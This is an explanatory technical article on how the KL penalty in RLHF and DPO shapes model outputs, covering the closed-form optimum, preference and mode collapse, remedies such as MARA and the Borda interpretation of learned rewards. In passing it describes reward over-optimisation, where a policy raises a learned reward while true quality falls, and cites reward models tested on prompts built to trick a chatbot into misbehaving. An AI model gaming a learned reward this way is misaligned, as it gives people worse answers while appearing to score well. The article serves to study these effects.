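# Why KL-regularised RLHF can distort model outputs: the objective, the reference policy and the coverage of preference data

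## How preference training with a KL penalty works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Judges compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. During this training, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the work that turns a model of raw text into a usable assistant.

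Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard version of this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they used it to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked model-generated answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the fine-tuned model against that reward on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

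A model's policy, written π, is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible responses to a prompt. A real model faces many prompts, but most of the theory considers one at a time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), which studies how well RLHF serves users who disagree, takes this approach. With the prompt fixed, π(y) is the probability of response y.

### From comparisons to a reward

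Human choices are noisy, so the reward model needs an assumption about how a choice arises from a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that y beats y′ at

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance.

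Training uses maximum likelihood to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to a loss, which the optimiser minimises. This term is large when the model scores the loser higher. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the network that computes r is often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. With only two responses, the fitted gap can be calculated without a network. It is the logarithm of the odds, so a response that wins 73 of 100 comparisons scores about 1 higher than the other. The predicted choices depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them, and the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

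The model so far describes one hypothetical judge. Gölz and colleagues instead give each user their own utilities u, between 0 and 1, and a user picks x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the choice sharpness. A user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 5. If all users had the same utilities, the fitted reward would be β·u plus a constant, so the reward model would measure utility as intended. This relationship no longer holds when users have different utilities.

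### The penalty, the limit and the optimum

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before RLHF, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

summed over all responses, with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since swapping the policies changes the value. The average runs over the responses that the *new* policy gives, so the heavy charge falls on saying often what the reference would rarely say.

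The penalised objective sets a price λ, the KL weight, on each unit of divergence:

maximise E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The constrained objective sets a ceiling τ, the KL limit, instead:

maximise E[r(y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ.

A few lines of algebra solve the penalised version. Pull the factor −λ out of the whole expression, and what remains inside is the average of log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ))). The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it. The objective then equals λ·log Z minus λ times the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is to make the two distributions identical:

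π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Training in this idealised form reweights the reference policy. It can never introduce a response to which the reference gives probability zero.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.7 and 0.3·e ≈ 0.82, so the second response has a probability of about 0.54. At λ = 0.25 its weight is 0.3·e⁴ ≈ 16.4 and its probability is about 0.96. In both cases the judges prefer the second response 73 percent of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that under a weak penalty even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability, so a reward error that looked harmless at the fitting stage is amplified in the policy.

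Penalising divergence from the reference and limiting it produce the same policies. Suppose π solves the penalised problem and has divergence τ. Any policy with more reward and no more divergence would score higher on the penalised objective, so no such policy exists, and π also solves the problem with limit τ. Conversely, for every limit there is a λ at which the solution to the limited problem also solves the penalised one (λ = 0 if the limit does not bind). In the example, λ = 1 corresponds to a limit of about 0.12 and λ = 0.25 to a limit of about 1.00. Limits above log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20 have no effect, because even a policy that always gives the second response satisfies them. Gölz and colleagues prove the equivalence formally, though they call it standard, and use it to compare a trained policy fairly with the best policy at the same divergence or less.

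Despite this equivalence, a given λ does not always correspond to the same limit on divergence. If all rewards double, λ must also double to have the same effect. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that training runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore made the penalty act like a limit by choosing a target divergence and using a controller that raised the weight when divergence was above the target and lowered it when divergence was below.

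### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. It reads the formula for the optimum backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be r(y) = λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ·log Z. The sum Z is hopeless to compute for real language, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. The predicted probability that the winner beats the loser becomes

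σ( λ·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − λ·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ),

and a developer can adjust the language model's own weights until this fits the recorded choices. The two-response example confirms it: at λ = 1 the log ratios are about 0.58 and −0.42, and they differ by exactly the reward gap of 1. Gölz and colleagues show that the match with RLHF survives disagreement among users, so their results on RLHF carry over to DPO. Both arguments assume that the policy can take any shape at each prompt and that training finds the optimum. Real networks guarantee neither.

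### What judges saw, where training starts, what comes out

This procedure involves three distributions. Judges see responses drawn from the preference-data distribution μ. Training starts from the reference policy π_ref, and the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from it. Users get responses from the trained policy π.

μ and π_ref coincide when a developer samples both responses of each pair from the very model that RLHF is about to train. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard pipeline this way. Practice is looser. For InstructGPT most comparisons came from supervised models, but some came from models that had already been through PPO, and Ouyang and colleagues note that one can keep repeating the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy each time. After a few rounds the pooled data are a mixture of several generations of model, and π_ref is at most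 one of them. Lambert adds that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

Reusing a public dataset widens the gap further, because other models may have written the responses. When the original model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues built a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair. This reduces the gap, as they say, but does not remove it, because the substitute learns only from the preferred responses, while the judges saw the rejected ones too.

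The symbol β has different meanings in different papers. In most work on DPO it is the KL weight, but in work on distortion it is how reliably users choose the response they prefer. Gölz and colleagues warn in a footnote that the two quantities need not be equal.

| Symbol | Quantity | What some papers write instead |
|---|---|---|
| μ | preference-data distribution | D_x (Halpern and colleagues) |
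| π_ref | reference policy | ρ (Ziegler and colleagues), π_base (Halpern and colleagues) |
| λ | KL weight | β (Rafailov and colleagues), 1/β (Halpern and colleagues) |
| τ | KL limit | |
| β | choice sharpness | "temperature" (Gölz and colleagues), though a larger β means less noise |

### What the KL term is for, and who still uses it

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety so that the model does not converge on a single high-reward answer. Lambert writes that too much optimisation can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

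The first reason assumes that π_ref resembles μ, the distribution that produced the responses judges compared. A reward model is accurate, if anywhere, on responses like those. The penalty measures distance from π_ref, so it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate only to the extent that π_ref and μ are similar. The objective has no term that measures this similarity.

Trainers can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. They draw a response from the current model and compute the log ratio, which is the difference between its log-probabilities under the current and reference models. PPO-style training subtracts λ times this estimate from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm popular for reasoning models, puts an estimate into the loss function instead. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues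 (2025) examined four combinations of estimator and placement, and found that only the plain log ratio in the reward has the correct gradient on average. The same log ratio in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. The version usual in GRPO is also biased. When they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, putting the log ratio in the loss made several runs unstable, and the unbiased configuration gave better models. A theorem about the exact optimum of the objective may therefore not apply to what a particular code base optimises.

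Lambert reports that, as of September 2026, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty against a reference policy. Much of the newest training, however, uses a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, without using human preferences. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that many of these reasoning recipes have no KL term, and that when they do, its weight is usually a small constant (0.05 in one open code base). GLM-5's developers removed the KL term to speed up learning. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made breakdowns in training less severe but lowered the reward, and they set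 the penalty to zero.

His explanation is that a reward from a checking program is much harder to exploit than one learned from human choices, so there is less to guard against. In long runs with many tool calls, drift between the policy that generated the samples and the policy being trained is a more pressing problem, and newer methods target it. Shah and colleagues did find that a KL term can stabilise training on outdated samples, so whether to drop the penalty is unsettled even for reasoning models. Dropping it where a program can check the answer is also weak evidence for dropping it when training on human preferences, where the reward is itself an estimate.

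A preference-trained model can be worse than it should be because of collapse, distortion or over-optimisation, and each needs its own test. A policy collapses when it concentrates on few responses although others are as good or many users prefer them, which can happen even when the reward is correct. For example, a policy that always gives the same one of ten equally good answers has collapsed, but its users lose no average utility. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best policy within the KL limit and that of the trained policy. Measuring it requires the users' utilities, which can be only partly inferred from their choices. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while true quality falls.

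## Why the objective narrows outputs even when the reward is correct

Suppose the reward model is correct, so the gap between any two responses' rewards gives the share of people who prefer one to the other, and training finds the exact optimum of the penalised objective. The trained policy can still concentrate on far fewer responses than people's preferences, or the number of good answers, would suggest. Neither the data nor the reward is at fault here, so the objective must be the cause.

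### The odds of two responses

In the closed-form optimum, the constant Z cancels from the ratio of any two responses, which leaves

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / λ).

The odds after training are the reference odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and the KL weight, so the objective's effect on a given disagreement is easy to work out.

Suppose a user asks where to go for the weekend, the model can suggest either the sea or the mountains, and 60 percent of people prefer the sea. Under Bradley–Terry, the correct reward gap is log(60/40) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference policy suggests each equally often, the trained policy's odds of suggesting the sea are 1.5 at λ = 1, which matches the 60/40 split. At λ = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model suggests the sea 98 percent of the time. If the reference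 policy already suggests the sea 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9. Even at λ = 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5, and the model suggests the sea 93 percent of the time.

| Reference (sea/mountains) | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 51/49 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 93/7 | 99.8/0.2 |
| 10/90 | 10/90 | 14/86 | 86/14 |

No KL weight λ can turn a 90/10 reference into 60/40. The reward is higher for the sea, so every λ raises the odds above 9 to 1. A 10/90 reference can reach 60/40 with a λ of about 0.16, but a different pair of responses would need a different λ, and a training run normally uses one λ for all pairs.

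When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the odds between them stay the same as under the reference policy at every λ. Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03, and wrong answers take up the remaining 0.67. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. At λ = 1, the probabilities of the correct answers rise to 0.52 and 0.05. At λ = 0.1, they reach 0.91 and 0.09, and almost no probability is left for wrong answers. The rarer answer's probability has tripled, entirely at the expense of the wrong answers, but it is still a tenth of the other's. Weakening the penalty therefore does not make neglected correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

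### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually disregards a minority preference even though the reward reflects it correctly. In their opening example, 51 percent of judges prefer one response to another. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the majority's response. A penalty reduces this effect, but with a KL term the trained odds match the judges' odds in general only if λ = 1 and the reference gives every valid response the same probability, which no language model does. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the KL term passes the bias of the unaligned reference model on to the aligned one. Stopping training early reduces the effect but cannot remove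 it, because the training target is itself biased. Replacing KL with another measure from the broad family of f-divergences does not help either, because the reference odds still multiply the result.

For each of a set of prompts from a public dataset, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses and computed how the reference model divided its probability between them. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the shares were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length, and two answers of different length will usually have very unequal probabilities.

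That explanation also weakens the finding, because a pair of exact texts is a poor proxy for a pair of opinions. A model can express the same view in thousands of wordings, so a long answer may have a tiny probability even if the view it expresses is common in the model's output. The measurements show that the reference odds of individual texts are extreme, but not how often the trained model omits a minority view.

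For a remedy, Xiao and colleagues start from the policy they want:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

under which any two responses have exactly the odds that Bradley–Terry assigns to them. They then look for a term R(π(y)) which, added to the reward, makes this policy the optimum. At an optimum, R + πR′ must equal −r plus a constant for every response. In the target policy r is log π plus a constant, so R + πR′ = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of πR, and integrating gives R = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the solution. The average of −log π is the Shannon entropy of the policy, a standard measure of spread, so preference matching means maximising reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy.

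The KL penalty already contains this entropy, because −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref(y) over responses sampled from π. At λ = 1, standard RLHF is therefore preference matching plus this second term, which rewards responses that are likely under the reference policy and is the only source of the bias.

The KL term also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with only an entropy bonus in its place, the model's perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable its text is from one token to the next) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48, but one of its sample outputs was the word "thank" over and over. Almost all possible strings are meaningless, and the reward model has not learned to score them, yet an entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over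 them. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy term only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and the ordinary KL term below it.

To test this version, Xiao and colleagues measured preference-matching divergence, the average KL divergence between the trained model's split of a pair and the reward model's split, which is zero for a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, improvements of about 29 and 41 percent, though 1.57 is still far from a match. The Llama answers more than doubled in average length, from 108 to 254, and their perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Surprisingly, output entropy was lower than under standard RLHF in all eighteen reported settings, across both models, so the closer match on pairs did not come with more varied outputs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy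 on responses above it.

### An optimum that is already concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, took the same odds formula and asked what the optimum looks like at the settings people actually use. Their concern is with good answers in general rather than minority opinions, and they want a policy in which every high-reward response has a high probability. (ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the work in 2026.)

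Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, but their rewards differ by 0.1. With a KL weight of λ = 0.001, which is reportedly common, the optimal policy makes the better response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other, although a gap that small may well be noise in practice. Replacing the KL term with an entropy bonus leaves the same problem. When rewards are equal, as for several correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the KL-regularised policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the responses. In both situations, even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would produce a narrow policy, because that policy is the optimum of the objective.

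When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, λ determines which one the policy favours. The favoured response changes when λ equals the reward gap divided by the difference in log reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two good regions. The more familiar region had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula gives a switching point of about 0.13, and the trained policy favoured the familiar region at λ = 0.15 and the rare one at λ = 0.10. Covering both regions well requires a λ near the switching point, which is different for each pair of good responses.

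Many researchers have blamed this narrowing on the direction of the KL term. RLHF penalises reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is often described as "mode-seeking" because it penalises a policy only slightly for dropping responses that the reference gives often. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is thought to penalise such omissions heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting a rigid distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. A distribution flexible enough to match the target will do so under either direction of KL, so the result depends on which target the objective defines.

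With a forward penalty the optimum is

π(y) = λ · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two rewards are equal, so are the denominators, and the reference odds survive exactly as before. If they differ, a small λ still concentrates the policy, though more gently. In the weekend example with an even reference, the forward penalty gives 89/11 at λ = 0.1, where the usual one gives 98/2, and by λ = 0.01 it has reached 99/1. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with the forward penalty does not, in general, amount to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, so the reputation of forward KL for covering everything does not carry over.

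Their own fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. The developer picks a threshold above which a response counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, the algorithm takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + λ · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The second part is a bonus for rarer responses that exactly cancels the reference odds. In the earlier question with two correct answers, at λ = 0.1, the rarer answer's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 · log 10 ≈ 1.23, and each answer has a probability of about one half at the optimum. The reward for responses below the threshold does not change.

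GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a simple task. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random number that is either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often, and they were correct about as often as the ordinary runs.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward, using GRPO and RLOO, another policy-gradient algorithm, for comparison. They scored the answers to new prompts with a second reward model, and measured how much the answers varied in wording and in meaning and how many were functionally distinct.

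| | Reward on new prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did best on reward and variety of wording. Only its forward version stands out on the number of distinct answers, which has a standard error of about 0.25. Variety of meaning fell in every trained model, including MARA. The results in drug discovery were also modest. For a model that writes molecules as text, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another, while broad structural variety stayed about the same.

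Preference matching would preserve the 60/40 split, whereas MARA gives the sea and the mountains 50 percent each if both reach the threshold. If the mountains fall below it, MARA applies the ordinary formula to them. A threshold makes good sense where a checker marks answers right or wrong. With human preferences, someone has to choose where to set it, and in the open-ended experiment GX-Chen and colleagues used an upper percentile of each batch.

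### What the penalty does prevent

One could object to calling any of this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, the KL-regularised optimum is unique and also gives every response a positive probability. The paper infers that the policy cannot collapse onto one response or a few. Language models ordinarily give every string some probability, so they ordinarily meet this condition.

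The proof is sound, but the inference doesn't follow, because a probability can be positive and still negligible. No user will ever see a response with probability 10⁻⁴³. The odds formula gives a more useful guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can reduce the odds of one response against another by a factor of at most e^(1/λ). That factor is 2.7 at λ = 1, but e¹⁰⁰⁰ at λ = 0.001. The penalty therefore preserves variety when λ is comparable to the differences in reward, and hardly at all when λ is a thousand times smaller.

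A weak KL penalty may delay a decline in performance. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL term until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was about to decline. They then resumed training from that checkpoint with various KL weights, using the checkpoint as the reference. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. They saw the same pattern with two estimators of the KL term.

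A falling test score is not itself a loss of variety, but Huang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 steps. Raising λ reduced the reverse KL sharply, which is the direction the training penalises. It had much less effect on the forward KL, which is large when the policy almost never gives responses that the reference gives often. The policy could therefore stay close to the reference in reverse KL while losing part of its range of responses. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL and cite GX-Chen and colleagues in support, although that paper warns against this explanation. Huang and colleagues did not test a forward KL penalty, so their experiment cannot show whether the direction of the KL is the cause.

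### Pressure that the exact optimum leaves out

The task with the numbers 1 and 2 gives good reason to think that the closed form cannot fully explain why outputs narrow. Both answers earn the same reward, so the exact optimum keeps the reference odds. A run that ends with a single answer has narrowed further than that optimum, unless the reference already gave one answer almost all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that most runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the original model, but some settled on 2. The formula rules out settling on 2 at any λ, so something in the course of training must have caused it.

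Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate that push in expected return itself, the quantity that remains when the KL term is gone. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per response, which training moves in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. If a(y) is the advantage of a response, its reward minus the policy's current average, then

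d/dt log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = π(y₁)·a(y₁) − π(y₂)·a(y₂).

Each response's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because the policy learns more often from responses it samples more often. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good responses have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, so the gap between two equally good responses widens. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a rich-get-richer loop with an inevitable end, and say that KL regularisation "merely opposes this pressure".

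The claim has two limits. First, the gap between good responses widens only while worse ones remain, and it widens more and more slowly as those disappear. If all responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Second, Sinha and colleagues derive the equation for an objective with no KL term. A KL term in effect subtracts λ·log(π/π_ref) from each reward, and the policy stops changing once the result is the same for every response, which is the closed-form optimum. Their theorem is therefore most relevant to the many reasoning recipes that have dropped the penalty, and to runs where λ is so small that training ends long before the penalty matters.

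One proposed correction divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which cancels the multiplier and leads to a policy proportional to reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The corrected version covered all four and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

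This method is harder to apply to human preferences. Making probability proportional to reward only makes sense if the reward has a meaningful zero, and the zero of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would make the target policy nearly uniform. The method also estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a small group of samples. In free text, every sample is usually different, so the counts are all 1 and the correction has no effect unless someone first defines which texts count as the same outcome.

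The limits of the model family also narrow outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for valid answers and 0 for all others. If the policy can represent any distribution, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as λ shrinks. This is the reference with the invalid answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up, so it is as varied as the reference allows. The result is consistent with the charge that the objective is designed to collapse, because GX-Chen and colleagues expect a narrow outcome with equal rewards only where the reference already strongly favours some correct answers over others.

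A real network, however, may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case training can only produce an imperfect policy. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, where the filtered model has probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate policy stays close to these proportions but produces invalid output 7 percent of the time. Another gives a single answer 88 percent of the time and is invalid only 2 percent of the time. A policy's score is its share of valid output minus λ times its divergence. The varied policy has a divergence of about 0.44 and the narrow one about 1.22, so the narrow one scores higher when λ is below roughly 0.064. At the values of λ common in reasoning work, five points of accuracy outweigh nearly all the variety. Dymetman argues that this situation is usual in practice, and that lowering λ drives a limited model towards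 fewer and fewer valid answers. He relies on theory and a toy experiment, so it is still unknown how much of the narrowing in large models comes from this source.

### Collapse without a loss of average utility

Narrower outputs do not necessarily leave users worse off. When a policy gives a single response to a prompt, its average utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible responses, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best one. No other policy does better on this measure than one that always gives the response with the highest average utility, even though that policy has collapsed completely.

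Suppose the 60 percent who prefer the sea value it at 1 and the mountains at 0, and the other 40 percent have the reverse utilities. Always suggesting the sea yields an average utility of 0.60, while matching the 60/40 split yields 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. The 98/2 policy, which Xiao and colleagues would count as preference collapse, yields almost 0.60. Preference matching therefore has to be justified by fairness to the 40 percent, who rarely get their choice from the 98/2 policy. That justification fails if everyone mildly prefers the sea and picks it only 60 percent of the time because human choices are noisy. There is then no minority to protect, and matching the split gives every user the worse suggestion 40 percent of the time.

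Average utility also misses some of the value of variety because it counts only one response per user. A mathematician may sample a hundred attempts at a proof and need only one to work, and a writer who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Dymetman notes that reasoning models often do better on the first attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the model they started from.

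A varied policy can still serve people badly. With a 10/90 reference and λ = 1, the model suggests the sea 14 percent of the time and the mountains 86 percent, for an average utility of 0.43. This is the best result possible within the KL limit, because no policy with the same or lower divergence from the reference suggests the sea more often.

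## What one reward learned from disagreeing users measures

When users have different utilities, the share who prefer one response to another is an average over people:

p(x beats y) = average over users of σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))).

An average of different logistic curves is rarely logistic, so usually no single set of scores reproduces all the shares. Reward training still fits one score per response. That score measures how often the response beats the others in the dataset, which can differ from how much users value it.

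### A ranking by average win rate

Assume ideal conditions: unlimited comparisons, both responses in each pair drawn independently from μ, and a reward model free to give every response any score. The loss is then

L(r) = −Σ μ(y)·μ(z)·p(y beats z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

summed over all ordered pairs. A small increase in r(y) changes it at the rate

μ(y) · Σ μ(z)·[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y beats z)],

where the sum now runs over z. At the minimum this rate is zero for every y, which gives

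Σ μ(z)·p(y beats z) = Σ μ(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from μ (a response ties with itself). The right side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. This average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

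Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a method for rating players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did in 1957, but all of them assumed that one set of scores had generated the win rates. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF for the case where every pair is equally likely to be compared. The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who advocated the voting rule in the eighteenth century.

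Borda scoring ranks broadly acceptable responses highly. A response that most people like somewhat better than most alternatives can outrank one that narrowly wins every head-to-head comparison. This may be a sensible compromise, but Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Disagreement can also come from the instructions that judges receive. In Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, half the comparisons record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, each with a safe and a harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4 percent of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7 percent, and the combined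 model for 25.1 percent. The combined reward does not record which standard a judge was applying. They did not train chatbots against these rewards, so the figures describe the rewards alone.

### The same opinions in a different order

Because the Borda score is an average over μ, the reward depends on which responses the judges compared. Suppose that 60 percent of users prefer a to b, 55 percent prefer a to c, and 90 percent prefer b to c. These preferences can arise even if every user is consistent and chooses without noise, for example if 50 percent of users rank the responses a > b > c, 35 percent b > c > a, 10 percent c > a > b, and 5 percent b > a > c.

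If μ gives each response a probability of one third, b has a Borda score of (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60 and a has (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.55)/3 = 0.55. The reward model ranks b first, although a majority prefers a to b. If c comes up less often, with μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the score of a is still 0.55, but that of b drops to 0.45·0.4 + 0.45·0.5 + 0.10·0.9 = 0.495. The reward model then ranks a first, although no user's preferences have changed.

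Solving the equations for the rewards themselves shows where the fit goes wrong:

| | Users | Fit, equal sampling | Fit, c rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 60% | 45% | 56% |
| a beats c | 55% | 70% | 75% |
| b beats c | 90% | 75% | 70% |

No set of scores can match the first column, because a reward that got the first and third rows right would have a beating c 93 percent of the time. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and the fit has less of it on pairs that judges see often. With equal sampling, a third of the comparisons between different responses are between a and b. When c is rare, that share is 69 percent, and the fit ranks a and b correctly.

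The reward gap between a and b is small in both cases, about 0.22 in one direction and 0.23 in the other, but a weak KL penalty magnifies its effect on the policy. If the reference policy gives a and b equal probability and λ is 0.1, the trained policy favours b over a by about 9 to 1 with equal sampling, and a over b by about 9 to 1 when c is rare.

If a single set of scores fit all the win rates, any μ that includes every response would lead to the same reward, given enough data. The dependence on μ therefore comes from disagreement, or from another departure from the Bradley–Terry model. If a developer samples the comparisons from π_ref, a response's Borda score is the chance that a user would prefer it to the model's current output, but if the comparisons come from other models, the score is a win rate against answers that this model may hardly ever give. A KL limit can make the resulting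 error far more harmful.

The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena has the same weakness because it ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking is highly sensitive to which models the site pairs, and that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives users a reason to misreport their preferences. With equal sampling, b leads only because it does so well against c. If slightly more than three in ten of the users who rank the responses a, b, c claimed to prefer c to b, a, their real favourite, would overtake b.

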